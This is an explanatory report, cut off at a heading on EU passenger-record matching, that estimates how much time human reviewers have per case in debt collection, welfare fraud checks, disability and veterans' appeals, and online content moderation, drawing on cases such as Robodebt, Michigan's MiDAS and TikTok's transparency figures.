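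In 2014 the CFPB sued Frederick J. Hanna & Associates, a Georgia collection firm, alleging that one lawyer had signed more than 130,000 lawsuits in two years. The firm argued that the CFPB had no power over the practice of law, lost that argument in 2015, and settled for $3.1 million. Another collection firm, Pressler and Pressler, agreed to a $1 million penalty in 2016 after the CFPB found that its lawyers had sometimes spent less than 30 seconds on a case.

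The table shows the most time each person could have spent on each case, given the documented volumes and assuming eight-hour days, 20 or 21 working days a month, and no other work.

| Reviewer | Documented volume | Most time available for each |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TransUnion dispute clerk, 1990s | 10 disputes an hour | 6 minutes |
| Hanna lawyer, as alleged | 130,000 lawsuits in two years | Under 2 minutes |
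| Pressler lawyer, average day | 300 to 400 complaints | 72 to 96 seconds |
| GMAC affidavit signer | About 10,000 documents a month | About 1 minute |
| Pressler lawyer, day of Bock's complaint | 673 complaints | 43 seconds |

The Pressler lawyer spent four seconds on Bock's complaint, although he had time to spend 43. At that rate, all 673 of that day's complaints would have taken him about 45 minutes, so a shortage of time can't fully explain how little he did. The firm had designed his task as a comparison of two screens, which he could complete in four seconds.

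If the firm had told the lawyer to read the card agreement and the proof that Midland owned the debt, it would immediately have had too few lawyers. At ten minutes a case, he could have approved at most 48 lawsuits in an eight-hour day. The CFPB's 2016 order required the firm's lawyers to review specific account documents before suing. To obey such an order, a firm has to file fewer lawsuits or hire more lawyers.

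## Welfare: fraud flags, eligibility and appeals

Benefit agencies look for overpayments by comparing databases, typically checking the income a claimant declared against the wages her employer reported to the tax office. A mismatch may mean that she hid a job, or only that the two records cover different periods.

### The US rule on computer matches

Since 1988, section 552a(p) of the U.S. Code's *Title 5—Government Organization and Employees* has required agencies to independently verify information from a computer match before using it to reduce, stop or finally deny a federal benefit. The agency must also notify the person and let her contest the findings, as the Congressional Research Service's *Computer Matching and Privacy Protection* explains.

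If a match concerns income, the statute requires the agency to verify it by investigating and confirming how much income there was, whether the person could actually use it, and when they had it. The timing matters because many benefits depend on what someone earned in a particular week or month.

But the statute doesn't specify who must do this work, how many staff an agency needs or how long a check should take. An agency with five investigators and 50,000 mismatches has the same duty as one with 500 investigators. It can comply by not acting on most of the mismatches, because the rule only stops it from cutting benefits on unverified information. If it is under pressure to recover money, it may instead treat a quick look at a second database as verification.

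An agency's data integrity board, an internal committee, may also waive verification of another agency's benefit payment records if it is highly confident that they are accurate. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that agencies disagreed about which programmes the law covers, partly because official guidance was unclear.

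### Robodebt

For years, Australia's Department of Human Services compared benefit records with tax records, and a compliance officer examined each of the roughly 20,000 files a year with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. An automated scheme, popularly known as Robodebt, replaced this process. It began with pilots in 2015 and moved to an online platform in September 2016. That November, the responsible minister announced that the new system was starting 20,000 "compliance interventions" a week, according to CDOTrends' *The Robodebt Scandal*.

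The old process could not have handled 20,000 files a week. If an officer needed two hours to check a file and had 120 productive hours a month, the department would need 28 officers for 20,000 files a year and more than 1,400 for 20,000 a week.

The department avoided this by making recipients do the checking. It sent them a letter asking them to explain the discrepancy, and if they did not supply payslips or other evidence, the system could estimate their earnings by averaging. Suppose a woman earned A$13,000 in six months of work, then lost her job and claimed benefits for six months. Averaging would spread her wages over the year's 26 fortnights, so she would appear to have earned A$500 in each fortnight on benefits, when she had truthfully reported no earnings. An officer who looked at the dates of her employment could have seen the mistake.

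The Robodebt scheme ended in 2020, after the Federal Court found it unlawful in late 2019. By then it had more than 500,000 victims, according to the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. The Royal Commission, led by former judge Catherine Holmes, reported in 2023 and called the removal of people from the process a key factor in the harm. It also found serious failings in the public service and in the institutions that should have stopped the scheme years earlier. The Australian Government accepted all 56 recommendations, some only in principle.

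Not all of the 20,000 weekly interventions were debts. According to BTW Media, an Australian Senate inquiry warned that the name Robodebt obscures the difference between the letters that opened a case and the notices that demanded money. The name also covers several versions of the scheme, and staff were more involved in the later ones.

Automation changed which cases the department pursued as well as who checked them. Officers had previously worked on the 20,000 most suspicious files, while the online system pursued far less suspicious ones. Some of the additional errors would therefore have occurred even if reviewers had been as careful as before. More staff would not have prevented the errors caused by averaging either, if the department had told them to rely on it.

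### Michigan's fraud findings, with and without an investigator

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency made a similar error, and its records allow a rare comparison of fraud findings made by software alone with those a person had also handled. Its system, MiDAS, identified suspected fraud and assessed penalties between October 2013 and August 2015. The agency later reviewed 62,784 cases in which it had penalised someone who had not appealed, and published the results in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

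| How the agency made the original finding | Cases reviewed | Findings reversed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Computer program alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer program, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

A widely quoted error rate of 93% comes from an earlier, incomplete review that Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported. The final rates are lower, but they still amount to about 34,000 wrongful findings by the software and nearly 10,000 in cases that had gone to an investigator.

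The error rate was half as high in cases that investigators handled, but their review may not be the reason. The agency did not send them cases at random, and the ones they received may have contained better evidence from the start. The table also covers only people who were penalised, so it leaves out every flag that an investigator dismissed. Investigators were much more useful than the 44% suggests if they dismissed thousands of bad flags, but they were mostly confirming the software's flags if they dismissed hardly any.

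The reasons for the reversals show why a person's involvement so often failed to help. Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency reversed 6,872 findings in its first 14,454 reviews of cases with some staff involvement, according to its *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). In 72% of the reversals, the agency had averaged a claimant's wages over a whole quarter and concluded that she was working in weeks when she claimed benefits. The US Department of Labor later disallowed this practice. An investigator who followed the agency's method would have repeated the software's mistake however long she spent on the file.

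Investigating properly would also have taken more time, because the investigator would have had to ask the employer for a week-by-week breakdown of wages, which the agency says employers often failed to provide. In another 15% of the reversals, reviewers reached the claimant and learned something new. Only 7.5% were based on information that had arrived after the decision and was already in the agency's files.

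A reversal did not always mean that the agency had paid the right amount. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency says that in most of the reversed cases, people had received money they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. The penalties depended on intent, which is much harder for software to establish than a mismatch between wages and claims.

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency stopped using a computer to decide fraud cases in August 2015 and assigned those decisions to trained staff. A legal settlement made the change binding in 2017, according to the agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017). The agency's accounts of its review don't include the investigators' caseloads, so they can't be used to determine how much haste contributed to the 44%.

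### Clerks who could change the result

Clerks at Polish job centres could correct the profiles that software assigned to unemployed people, but hardly ever did. From 2014 to 2019, the centres used a computer-based interview, described in *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?*, to sort every unemployed person into one of three profiles. The clerk chose answers from fixed lists, including one of 22 possible obstacles to finding work, and software calculated the profile. HIIG, a German internet research institute, reports that 2% of people were in the first profile, 65% in the second and 33% in the third.

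The profile determined what help someone could apply for. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska found in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* that the system excluded many people from employment programmes and gave them no right to appeal. The clerk was therefore the only person likely to notice a mistake in time.

Clerks changed the computed profile in fewer than one case in 100. They had little time to think about individual results, some feared their supervisors' reaction, and many assumed that the computer was objective. HIIG adds that the rules made it difficult to change a profile. These explanations make it doubtful that the software was right in more than 99% of cases.

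The count of overrides may understate the clerks' influence. A clerk who thought a man needed training could pick a different obstacle from the list, and the software would give him a better profile without recording an override. This helps only people whose clerk understands the scoring and is willing to manipulate it. Fundacja Panoptykon, a Polish digital rights group that collected statistics from 100 job centres, recommended giving unemployed people a right to appeal.

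British officials have also relied on a human decision-maker to justify automated flags. In 2024 the Department for Work and Pensions was using machine learning to flag possible fraud in requests for advance payments of Universal Credit, the country's main working-age benefit. Its own analysis found that the tool disproportionately selected some groups, including certain age groups and nationalities. The department saw no immediate cause for concern, partly because a member of staff made the final decision. This is reasonable if caseworkers are able and willing to clear wrongly flagged claims quickly. But even when the final decision is fair, the groups the tool over-selects still bear more of the burden of extra investigation.

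### Social Security judges' quotas and caps

The best records of throughput quotas in welfare come from appeals, where people mostly review other people's decisions. These records show how workload affects adjudicators in general, so they are only indirect evidence about the review of automated decisions. A judge hearing an appeal has the file, the claimant and often expert witnesses in front of her, and no computer-generated answer to confirm.

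In the United States, someone who is refused disability benefits can ask for a review by another examiner and then for a hearing before an administrative law judge. These judges work for the Social Security Administration (SSA) but decide cases independently. In 2007, facing a large backlog, the SSA told them to issue 500 to 700 decisions and dismissals a year.

GAO's *Social Security Disability* (2021) found no record of how the SSA had chosen those numbers. Officials said most judges were already reaching 500, but GAO found that only 34% had done so in 2005, 41% in 2006 and 43% in 2007, although these figures include judges who worked part of the year. The SSA has never measured how long a case takes. It kept the goal as case files grew to five times their earlier average size. Of the 54 judges GAO surveyed, 47 said the goal was too high.

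The SSA called the number an expectation but had ways to enforce it. From April 2017, a judge who wanted to work from home had to schedule an average of 50 hearings a month. A judge could also lose her job for low productivity. *Shapiro v Social Security* (2015), a lawyer's commentary, describes a federal appeals court ruling that upheld one such dismissal.

How many cases a judge finished also depended on staff, who prepare the files and write up most of the judges' decisions. The SSA hired almost 700 decision writers in 2018 and 2019, and in 2019, 81% of fully available judges met the goal, the highest share in the seven years GAO examined. The share fell to 18% in 2020, when the pandemic closed hearing offices.

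The upper number worked as a cap. According to GAO, judges needed permission to exceed 700, and the SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Administrative Law Judges with the Highest and Lowest Allowance Rates* (2025) says managers limited new assignments to keep judges from deciding too many cases. The office's *Oversight of ALJ Workload Trends* found that individual judges issued as many as 3,620 decisions and dismissals in 2010. A judge with 120 productive hours a month would have about 24 minutes for each of 3,620 cases.

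This cap was a management policy, so managers could drop it. In fiscal year 2023, the SSA had neither a minimum number of cases nor a limit on assignments, and the average fell to 301 per judge. The SSA Office of the Inspector General explains that the goal normally applies only when enough hearing requests are waiting.

### The judges' lawsuit

The judges' union sued over the goal, arguing that it was really a quota and interfered with their independence. The union based its case on the extra work it takes to deny a claim. A claimant can appeal a denial, so the judge has to write a decision that will withstand review, whereas nobody appeals an award. A judge who is short of time will therefore grant some claims that she would have refused after a longer look.

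The union lost in *Association of Administrative Law Judges v. Colvin*. Writing for a federal appeals court, Posner (2015) assumed for the sake of argument that the goal was a quota and that it might lower the quality of decisions. He compared the judges to workers who debone chickens on a conveyor belt. If the belt speeds up, they leave more bones in the meat, but nobody would say that the employer has compromised their independence. He reasoned that the SSA wanted faster decisions and was not trying to increase awards, so any effect on outcomes was incidental, and the statute gave the judges no remedy for it.

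Posner suggested that if the SSA restricted every hearing to 15 minutes purely for efficiency, the effect might be serious enough to violate the constitutional right to due process. The third judge, Kenneth Ripple, agreed that the union should lose but doubted that courts could distinguish between quotas based on their motive. He pointed out that well-meaning managers can also do serious damage, and that a claimant might be able to raise the issue even if the administrative law judges could not.

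Ripple's point seems the stronger one for claimants, because a hurried hearing is just as bad for them when the hurry is unintentional. But the lawsuit concerned the judges' rights as employees and did not settle how much time a claimant is entitled to.

There is some evidence that the union was right about the effect. Posner acknowledged that judges who decided the most cases also awarded benefits more often. Judges awarded benefits in 67% of decisions in 2010 and in 57% in 2023, when they were handling far fewer cases. Most of the 12 judges with the lowest award rates in 2023 also decided fewer cases than colleagues in their office. This does not prove that the quota caused extra awards, because the SSA had in the meantime introduced new rules on evidence and begun to scrutinise judges with unusually high award rates.

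Appeals Council review, the SSA's main check on quality, reveals little about which judges were right. In 2023 one judge awarded benefits in 91% of decisions and another in the same office did so in 21%. The SSA assigns cases in rotation, so chance can't easily explain such a large difference. Yet for most of the judges at either extreme, the Council agreed with more than 70% of the decisions it reviewed. It asks whether substantial evidence supports a decision, and a long medical file may contain enough to support either result.

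### Quotas and quality at the Board of Veterans' Appeals

Veterans who are refused disability benefits can appeal to the Board of Veterans' Appeals. About 1,000 attorneys there read the files and draft decisions, and a judge reviews each draft and signs it. This is closer to reviewing a machine's output than a Social Security hearing is, because the judge starts with a proposed decision and can accept it by signing.

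The Board told GAO that it sets no individual quota for judges, but it does set one for the attorneys. In an undated grievance, their union, AFGE Local 17, objected that they could not reach 169 decisions a year without working nights and weekends. According to testimony from AFGE, the local's parent union, judges with at least seven years' experience issued far more, between 13 and 26 a week in late 2021 and early 2022, while inexperienced judges issued between one and six a week.

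The table converts these numbers into time, again assuming 120 productive hours a month.

| Adjudicator | Cases | Average time for each |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Social Security judge, lower end of goal | 500 a year | 2.9 hours |
| Social Security judge, upper end of goal | 700 a year | 2.1 hours |
| Social Security judges, 2023 average | 301 a year | 4.8 hours |
| Board attorney, under the earlier quota | 169 a year | 8.5 hours |
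| Experienced Board judge, 2021–22 | 13 to 26 a week | 1.1 to 2.1 hours |

An hour is far longer than the four seconds a debt collector's lawyer spent on a claim, but some veterans' files run to thousands of pages. An opening statement at a U.S. House of Representatives hearing in the 113th Congress (2013–15) alleged that higher production targets had led Board judges to sign cases without reviewing them. The Board's output rose a further 62%, from 52,661 decisions in 2017 to 85,288 in 2018. *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer*, an article from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, notes that the Board still reported 94% accuracy for 2018.

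That rate depends on a narrow definition of error. In *VA Disability Benefits*, GAO director Curda (2023) testified that the Board's quality reviewers check a random sample of draft decisions but count only mistakes they consider "undebatable". A majority of the reviewers and their chief must agree before they report one, and the judge may then decline to correct it. GAO could not verify the published rate for two of the four years it examined, because the Board had lost the original data.

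Veterans can appeal the Board's decisions to a separate court. Over three years, that court sent back about 80% of the decisions it considered, and CCK Law's *Seven Years of the Appeals Modernization Act* (2026) reports that the share is still about 80%.

Neither figure is the Board's true error rate. The 94% leaves out anything debatable, including many failures to weigh the evidence properly. The 80% covers only veterans who went to court, who probably had stronger cases than those who gave up. The court often returns a case because the Board explained its decision badly, and the veteran may lose again after the Board writes a better explanation. Even so, the court would be unlikely to find this many faults if the Board's own checks were catching most of them. GAO recommended that the Board also study whether its judges decide similar cases consistently, and the Board refused.

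The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which includes the Board, has since raised the attorneys' quota. NOTUS's *The VA's Race to Shrink Its Backlog Is Leading to 'Egregious' Mistakes*, a 2026 news report, describes a union-commissioned survey in which 97% of the Board's attorneys said the new quota made errors more likely, and 93% said they no longer had time for a completely fresh review. The union opposes the quota, so the survey is better evidence of how attorneys feel about it than of how many mistakes they make. One attorney said that colleagues return a case to the regional office after finding the first mistake and leave any others for somebody else. An attorney can meet the quota this way, but the veteran has to wait for a second appeal to uncover the remaining mistakes.

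The department is also speeding up initial claims, partly with automation. MeriTalk reports that the average processing time fell from 141.5 days to 80.7, and that the VA put its accuracy at 94%. The department's inspector general finds more errors than the VA because her auditors look for any breach of law or policy, while the VA uses a limited checklist. A veterans' lawyer told NOTUS he believes some staff have an incentive to think, "AI said it's good, I'll just click approve", but he offered no count of how often this happens.

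In the last quarter of 2025, the VA completed nearly 30,000 more claims than in the same period two years earlier but granted 9,000 fewer. The mix of claims may have changed. If haste contributed, it pushed claims staff towards refusal, whereas the Social Security judges said it pushed them towards awards. The direction depends on which decision takes less work, as it did with the patent examiners.

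The attorneys' quota is in dispute. On 13 March 2026 a federal court in Rhode Island ordered the VA to reinstate a union contract it had cancelled, and the department appealed, according to AFGE Local 17's *Links and Documents for Board Attorneys*. The union says the Board has still not restored the earlier standards for attorneys, and an arbitrator will hear its grievance. The union also points out, in *We Haven't Forgotten that You're Lawyers*, that the Board has budgeted for 20,000 fewer decisions in 2027 than in 2025 and more than 100 fewer staff.

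## Online content: takedowns and appeals

Social media platforms decide far more cases than any lender or benefits agency. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) covers 630 million records of moderation decisions that the eight largest platforms sent to a public EU database in the second half of 2025. Spending one minute on each would take 10.5 million hours, or six months of work for about 14,600 reviewers with 120 productive hours a month. EU law mostly requires human review only after somebody complains.

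### Complaints, copyright filters and terrorist content

The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022), or DSA, lets users complain to a platform that has removed their post, suspended their account or refused to act on something they reported. Article 20(6), reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, requires platforms to decide these complaints "under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff" and not by automated means alone. Because this requirement applies only after a user complains, a platform can remove a post without anyone having looked at it.

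"Supervision" could mean that an employee reads each complaint, or that a manager oversees software that answers them. The ban on deciding solely by automated means favours the first reading, because software still decides any complaint that no employee examines, even if a manager oversees the software. *Enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA)*, a 2026 European Parliament question, asks the European Commission how it checks that platforms obey this ban. It also cites a report that proceedings often remained undecided after 90 or even 180 days.

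Article 17(9) of the 2019 Copyright Directive, in the European Union's *Measures to Achieve a Well-Functioning Marketplace for Copyright*, makes decisions to block or remove uploads "subject to human review". The phrase appears in a sentence about complaints, so it most naturally means that a person must review the decision when the uploader disputes it. On that reading, a filter may block a video at upload without a person reviewing it first.

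Poland argued that these filters violated freedom of expression. The EU's Court of Justice rejected the challenge in *Poland v Parliament and Council* (2022) because it considered the directive's safeguards sufficient. But it held that a filter is unlawful if it can't adequately distinguish lawful uploads from unlawful ones. A platform therefore can't use such a filter and rely on human reviewers to correct its mistakes.

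Under the European Union's regulation on terrorist content, a platform has one hour to remove a post after a national authority orders it to. The authority must explain why the post is terrorist content, and the platform's staff don't have to repeat that judgment. If they notice an obvious mistake in the order, they can ask for clarification, and the hour starts only when they receive it. When an order comes from abroad, the authority in the platform's home country also has 72 hours in which it may scrutinise the order.

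Religion and Security reports that critics fear the one-hour limit pushes platforms towards automatic removal. The regulation doesn't oblige platforms to use automated tools, but under its preamble exposed platforms should be reachable at any time. For a small company without a night shift, software may be the only affordable way to comply.

The regulation calls for more human involvement when a platform searches for terrorist content itself. If authorities find that a platform is exposed to such content, it must take protective measures, and it may choose "appropriate staffing" as one of them. If it uses software, it must provide safeguards against removing lawful material, particularly "human oversight and verification". "Verification" suggests that someone looks at actual posts, but the regulation does not specify whether they check all of them or a sample.

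The difference matters because the regulation exempts journalism, research, art and material that counters terrorism, and requires an assessment of a post's true purpose. The same execution video may be propaganda on one account and evidence of a war crime on another. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights found, from research and expert interviews, that moderating terrorist content can disproportionately affect Muslims and Arabic speakers, while far-right content often receives less scrutiny.

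### Removal deadlines that require no reviewer

The US *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) covers sexual images published without the consent of the person shown, including realistic fakes. Platforms must remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request, and must make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies. The FTC, the US consumer protection agency, began enforcing the removal duty on 19 May 2026, according to Techopedia's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act Gives Platforms 48 Hours to Remove Deepfakes*.

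The act's removal provisions don't require a person to look at the image, and they give the uploader no right of appeal. They also make removal the safer choice for a platform, which can face FTC enforcement for wrongly leaving an image up but is not liable for removing one in good faith, on facts that make its unlawful publication apparent, even if the image turns out to be lawful.

Removal is probably right in most of these cases, and each hour an intimate image stays online can do lasting harm. Forty-eight hours also leaves time for a person to review the request. The harder cases involve false requests, such as those against a news photograph or a film whose performer consented. A reviewer can't tell from an image whether the person shown consented, so she would have to contact the uploader, and the act gives the platform no reason to pay for that.

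India requires platforms to use automation. Since 20 February 2026, its amended IT Rules have required them to remove unlawful content within three hours of an order, down from 36 (SCC Online, 2026). Other deadlines include two hours for certain complaints and seven days for users' grievances (Bar and Bench), so a user whose post is removed within three hours may wait a week for an answer.

Rule 4(4) previously required large platforms only to "endeavour" to use automated tools. Sinha (2026) reports in *India's Opposition Party Takes Meta's Automated Takedowns to Court* that it now requires them to find and block anything "exactly identical" to material they have already removed on official notice. Vengattil and Kalra (2026) report in *What is Modi's automated takedown law* that the rule also requires "appropriate human oversight" and periodic checks of the tools for accuracy and bias. A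 platform could provide this oversight of the system without anyone examining a particular post.

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, restricted 5.44 million items in India in the first half of 2026, up from 41,357 in the previous six months. The company attributes the increase to software finding "100% identical copies", not to more official requests. The youth wing of the opposition Congress party disputes that. Its petition to the Delhi High Court describes birthday greetings, a wedding invitation and a tribute that were blocked although they shared only the name or photograph of the party's leader, Rahul Gandhi.

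Both accounts could be partly right. If officials order the removal of a post containing a photograph of Gandhi, software may correctly find the same photograph in a wedding invitation. A person would probably see at once that the two posts are different. Meta has not confirmed that this is what happened.

Human checks on this scale would have been possible. At 30 seconds each, 5.44 million items would take about 45,000 hours, or 63 reviewers working for six months, which is a small number for a company with more than 500 million users in India. At five minutes each, the same items would take 630 reviewers. Meta would need more in practice, because reviewers have to cover nights and many languages, and most of the work probably arrived after the rule changed in February.

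The court adjourned the Congress case until 18 January 2027. It is also considering a challenge from LiveLaw (2026), a legal news site that lost two Instagram reels reporting on Supreme Court proceedings.

### How long moderators spend on each item

The best-known figures on how fast moderators work come from journalists and lawsuits, and most are several years old. In 2017, the Guardian published Facebook's internal moderation rules along with accounts of moderators' working conditions. In 2019, The Verge interviewed current and former Facebook moderators at a contractor's office in Phoenix, Arizona. Former moderators sued YouTube in 2020 and TikTok in 2021, alleging that the work had caused psychological harm.

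| Platform and task | Source | Reported pace |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Facebook, potentially harmful posts | The Guardian, 2017 | Often about 10 seconds for a decision |
| Facebook, posts in Phoenix | The Verge, 2019 | Under 30 seconds each, up to 400 a day |
| YouTube, videos | Lawsuit, 2020 | 100 to 300 a day |
| TikTok, videos | Lawsuit, 2021 | No more than 25 seconds each, with 3 to 10 on screen at once |

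The lawsuits' figures are allegations by plaintiffs, who have a reason to stress the pace. If the TikTok figure is right, a moderator watching three videos at once for 25 seconds could give each about eight seconds of undivided attention. The YouTube figure is less extreme, since 300 videos in an eight-hour day allow 96 seconds each, and 100 allow almost five minutes.

At 30 seconds each, 400 Facebook posts take three hours and 20 minutes to review, well short of a full shift. Dividing an eight-hour shift evenly among 400 posts would give 72 seconds per post. Breaks, training and longer videos may account for the rest of the shift. The 400 posts may also reflect an unusually busy day.

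The Phoenix moderators also had to meet a 95% accuracy target. According to The Verge, they made about 1,500 decisions a week, and auditors rechecked 50 or 60 of them. With 50 checks, three mistakes are enough to miss the target, and a moderator whose true accuracy is exactly 95% would miss it by chance in nearly half of all weeks. Moderators therefore have good reason to choose the answer they expect the auditor to choose, even if they read the post differently.

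### Spam, satire and disputed news

Ten seconds may be enough for a moderator to review spam. If an account created that morning has posted the same link to a fake pharmacy 500 times, the moderator can see the evidence on one screen and doesn't need to know anything about who runs the account. Mistakes are also relatively easy to fix, because a real business can ask for its link to be restored.

Satire often depends on context outside the post. *Meta Streamlines State Censorship in India with Automated Takedowns* (Iyer, 2026) describes the Cockroach Janata Party, which young Indians formed after the country's chief justice compared unemployed youth to cockroaches in May 2026. Because calling people insects is a familiar form of hate speech, a moderator who had not heard the judge's remark could easily mistake the party's cockroach jokes for abuse of the people making them.

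The party's Instagram account became temporarily unavailable in India after a protest in July. Its founder blamed Prime Minister Narendra Modi, not a moderator who had missed the joke. But a moderator couldn't tell from one of the party's memes alone where its name came from, and would have to look it up or already follow Indian politics.

Disputed news takes even longer to review. If a user posts a three-minute video of an explosion and claims that it happened today in a particular city, a moderator with 25 seconds can't watch it all at normal speed. To judge the claim, she might have to search for older copies of the video, compare the buildings with street photographs and read local reports. This can take hours, and she may find that nobody knows yet whether the claim is true.

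Like a patent examiner, the reviewer needs time to search for evidence, and courts expect such time too. Vargas (2025), in *The digital prior restraints*, recalls that three US Supreme Court judges complained in 1971 of having less than a week to decide whether newspapers could publish a secret report on the Vietnam War.

A platform can't spend a week reviewing every post, but it could send spam to a fast queue and reserve slower ones for politics, news and humour. Sorting would create mistakes too, because software that can't recognise satire will also send some of it to the spam queue.

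### TikTok's removals and its moderators

The DSA requires large platforms to report how much content they remove and how many people moderate content in the EU. According to Social Media Today, TikTok removed about 104 million items in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them automatically and without human review. It reported 3,738 moderators.

That leaves about 6.1 million removals with some human involvement, or roughly 1,640 per moderator over six months. If each moderator had 120 productive hours a month, the team had 2.7 million hours over that period, or 26 minutes for each of those removals.

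TikTok's moderators don't necessarily spend 26 minutes on a video, because they also examine posts they leave up, which aren't counted among the removals, and some may handle complaints or check the software. At 30 seconds an item, they could examine 53 posts for every one they removed. Because the removal figures fit either pace, an outsider can't tell whether reviewers are rushed without also knowing how many posts they examined and left up.

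The same assumptions are better suited to estimating how many people TikTok would need to check all 98 million automated removals.

| Time for each item | Items 3,738 moderators could examine in six months | Moderators needed to check every automated removal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 seconds | 969 million | 378 |
| 30 seconds | 323 million | 1,133 |
| 5 minutes | 32 million | 11,327 |

TikTok could have a person review every automated removal for 30 seconds by assigning less than a third of its current moderators, though they would have to stop their current work. If each review took five minutes, it would need three times as many moderators as it has now. A law that required human review without specifying how thorough it must be would probably result in 30-second reviews.

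Whether this would be worth doing depends on how often the software is wrong. TikTok reported that 97.6% of its automated decisions in the second half of 2025 were "confirmed as correct", according to Social Media Today. Global Dating Insights reports that TikTok made 112 million removals in that period, 93.8% of them automated. If 2.4% of the automated removals were wrong, TikTok made about 2.5 million mistaken removals in six months. That estimate is sound only if TikTok checked a random sample. If it counted a decision as correct whenever no appeal succeeded, the true number is higher, because many people never appeal.

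The reports themselves also call for caution, because Trujillo and colleagues found problems with formatting, timeliness, consistency and completeness on all eight platforms. They cite earlier research in which X, Facebook and Instagram reported heavy use of solely automated moderation in one place but recorded their decisions as not fully automated in another. The split between human and automated decisions used in this calculation may therefore depend partly on which document it comes from.

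### How many complaints succeed

The European Commission announced in February 2026 that users had appealed 165 million moderation decisions through platforms' internal systems since the DSA began to apply, and that platforms had reversed 30% of them. Spread over two years, that is nearly 6.9 million complaints a month. If each complaint took five minutes to review, platforms would need almost 4,800 reviewers with 120 productive hours a month, or 478 if each took 30 seconds.

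TikTok and Meta together reported about 9,600 EU moderators in the latest figures. Spending five minutes on each of the 165 million complaints would take the equivalent of half these moderators, although the complaints concern other platforms too. The largest platforms also had to comply several months before the rest, so the true monthly average may be somewhat lower.

A reversal rate of 30% is far higher than the override rate at the Polish job centres, which suggests that platforms do more than confirm their first decisions. It doesn't show that a person changed the result, because a second piece of software can also reverse the first one's decision. It also isn't the error rate for all removals, because it depends on who complains.

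Users who lose can go to an independent dispute body. These bodies overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed, according to the Commission. One of them, Appeals Centre Europe, covers Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest, Threads, TikTok and YouTube, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). It received more than 24,000 disputes in the year to March 2026 (Euronews, 2026). It reviewed 1,400 decisions to leave up posts that users had reported as hate speech, and overturned 70% of them.

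Those 1,400 cases are not a random sample, but they do show that some mistakes leave harmful posts online.

Staff can also fail to correct a mistake because the user has no way to explain it. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, the Commission reached a preliminary view that Meta's appeals process makes it difficult for users to add explanations or supporting evidence. Meta denies breaching the DSA. If the Commission is right, the second reviewer of a satirical post may know no more about it than the first did, and more time would help little.

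HateAid (2025), a German organisation that supports victims of online abuse, tested reporting and appeals on five platforms using 301 posts. Qualified lawyers first reviewed each post under a strict two-person rule to make sure that it was very likely illegal. Platforms could use this method when they recheck a sample of complaints.

### Ofcom's expectations on resources

Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, issues codes of practice under the Online Safety Act 2023. Its codes on illegal content, in effect since March 2025, recommend that large services, and smaller ones with several serious risks, set targets for the speed and accuracy of moderation and provide enough resources to meet them. When planning those resources, services should consider the languages their UK users need and events that could suddenly increase the workload.

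A platform that follows the codes counts as complying with the relevant duties in the act, but it may choose other measures instead. The codes don't set a number of moderators or a minimum time per post, and a platform can moderate largely with software. Platforms also set their own targets, so a platform with low targets will need few moderators.

Setting targets for both speed and accuracy is still better than setting a throughput quota alone. If managers cut the time per post to meet the speed target, measured accuracy should fall, provided that somebody measures it honestly. A deadline such as India's three hours is not paired with an accuracy target.

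Ofcom expects human involvement in one automated process, the matching of images against a database of known child sexual abuse material. Moderators should check an appropriate proportion of the matches, and more of them if the software is less accurate. Checking only a proportion spares moderators from viewing thousands of copies of the same abusive image, while still giving the platform a chance to notice if its software starts blocking family photographs.

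### Fewer moderators and more software

TikTok's EU moderators fell 41%, from the 6,354 it reported in October 2024 to 3,738 in the first half of 2026, although the latest figure was 64 higher than in the previous six months. Meta's EU total fell from about 7,700 in March 2026 to about 5,900 in its next report, according to Social Media Today.

TikTok says its detection technology finds violations faster and limits how many people see them. When it put hundreds of British jobs at risk in August 2025, it said it was concentrating moderation in fewer locations and using technological advances. Unions accused it of putting corporate interests ahead of users' safety.

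Meta announced in March 2026 that it would use AI for more of its enforcement and rely less on outside contractors. It argued that software is better suited to repetitive reviews of graphic content and to scams and drug sales, where offenders keep changing tactics. Meta said people would still have a key role in the most serious decisions, such as appeals against disabled accounts.

The case for replacing human moderators with software is strongest for graphic content, because many moderators say the work has harmed them. Software is also good at recognising copies of videos that a person has already judged. Using it for these tasks would improve review if platforms moved the freed hours to satire, news and complaints. TikTok has instead reduced its human moderation since October 2024, removing about 314,000 productive hours a month, enough for nearly 3.8 million five-minute reviews.

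## Immigration: visas, border alerts and asylum

An online platform in the EU can remove a post before anyone has looked at it, but police must have a person check a software match about an airline passenger before they act on it.

### A check on every passenger match

This rule comes from the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2016/681* (2016), known as the PNR Directive after the "passenger name records" that airlines keep. Airlines send these records to a Passenger Information Unit in each member state, usually a day or two before departure. Software there compares them with police databases and with preset criteria for suspicious travel. A European Commission review (2020) gives examples of these criteria, including a route longer and more expensive than a tourist would choose, or luggage that doesn't suit the length of the stay.

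Suppose Maria Silva books a flight from São Paulo to Brussels, and the police are looking for a different Maria Silva. The software reports a match. Article 6(5) requires the match to be "individually reviewed by non-automated means", and Article 6(6) allows the unit to pass her details to the police only after that review. The rule covers every match but not other passengers, so reviewers have no chance to notice a wanted person the software missed.

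The reviewer may not have enough information to tell the two women apart. Passengers supply part of the booking data themselves, and a booking doesn't always include a date of birth. Details the airline reads from a passport are more reliable, but units receive them only sometimes.

### Why the Court relied on reviewers

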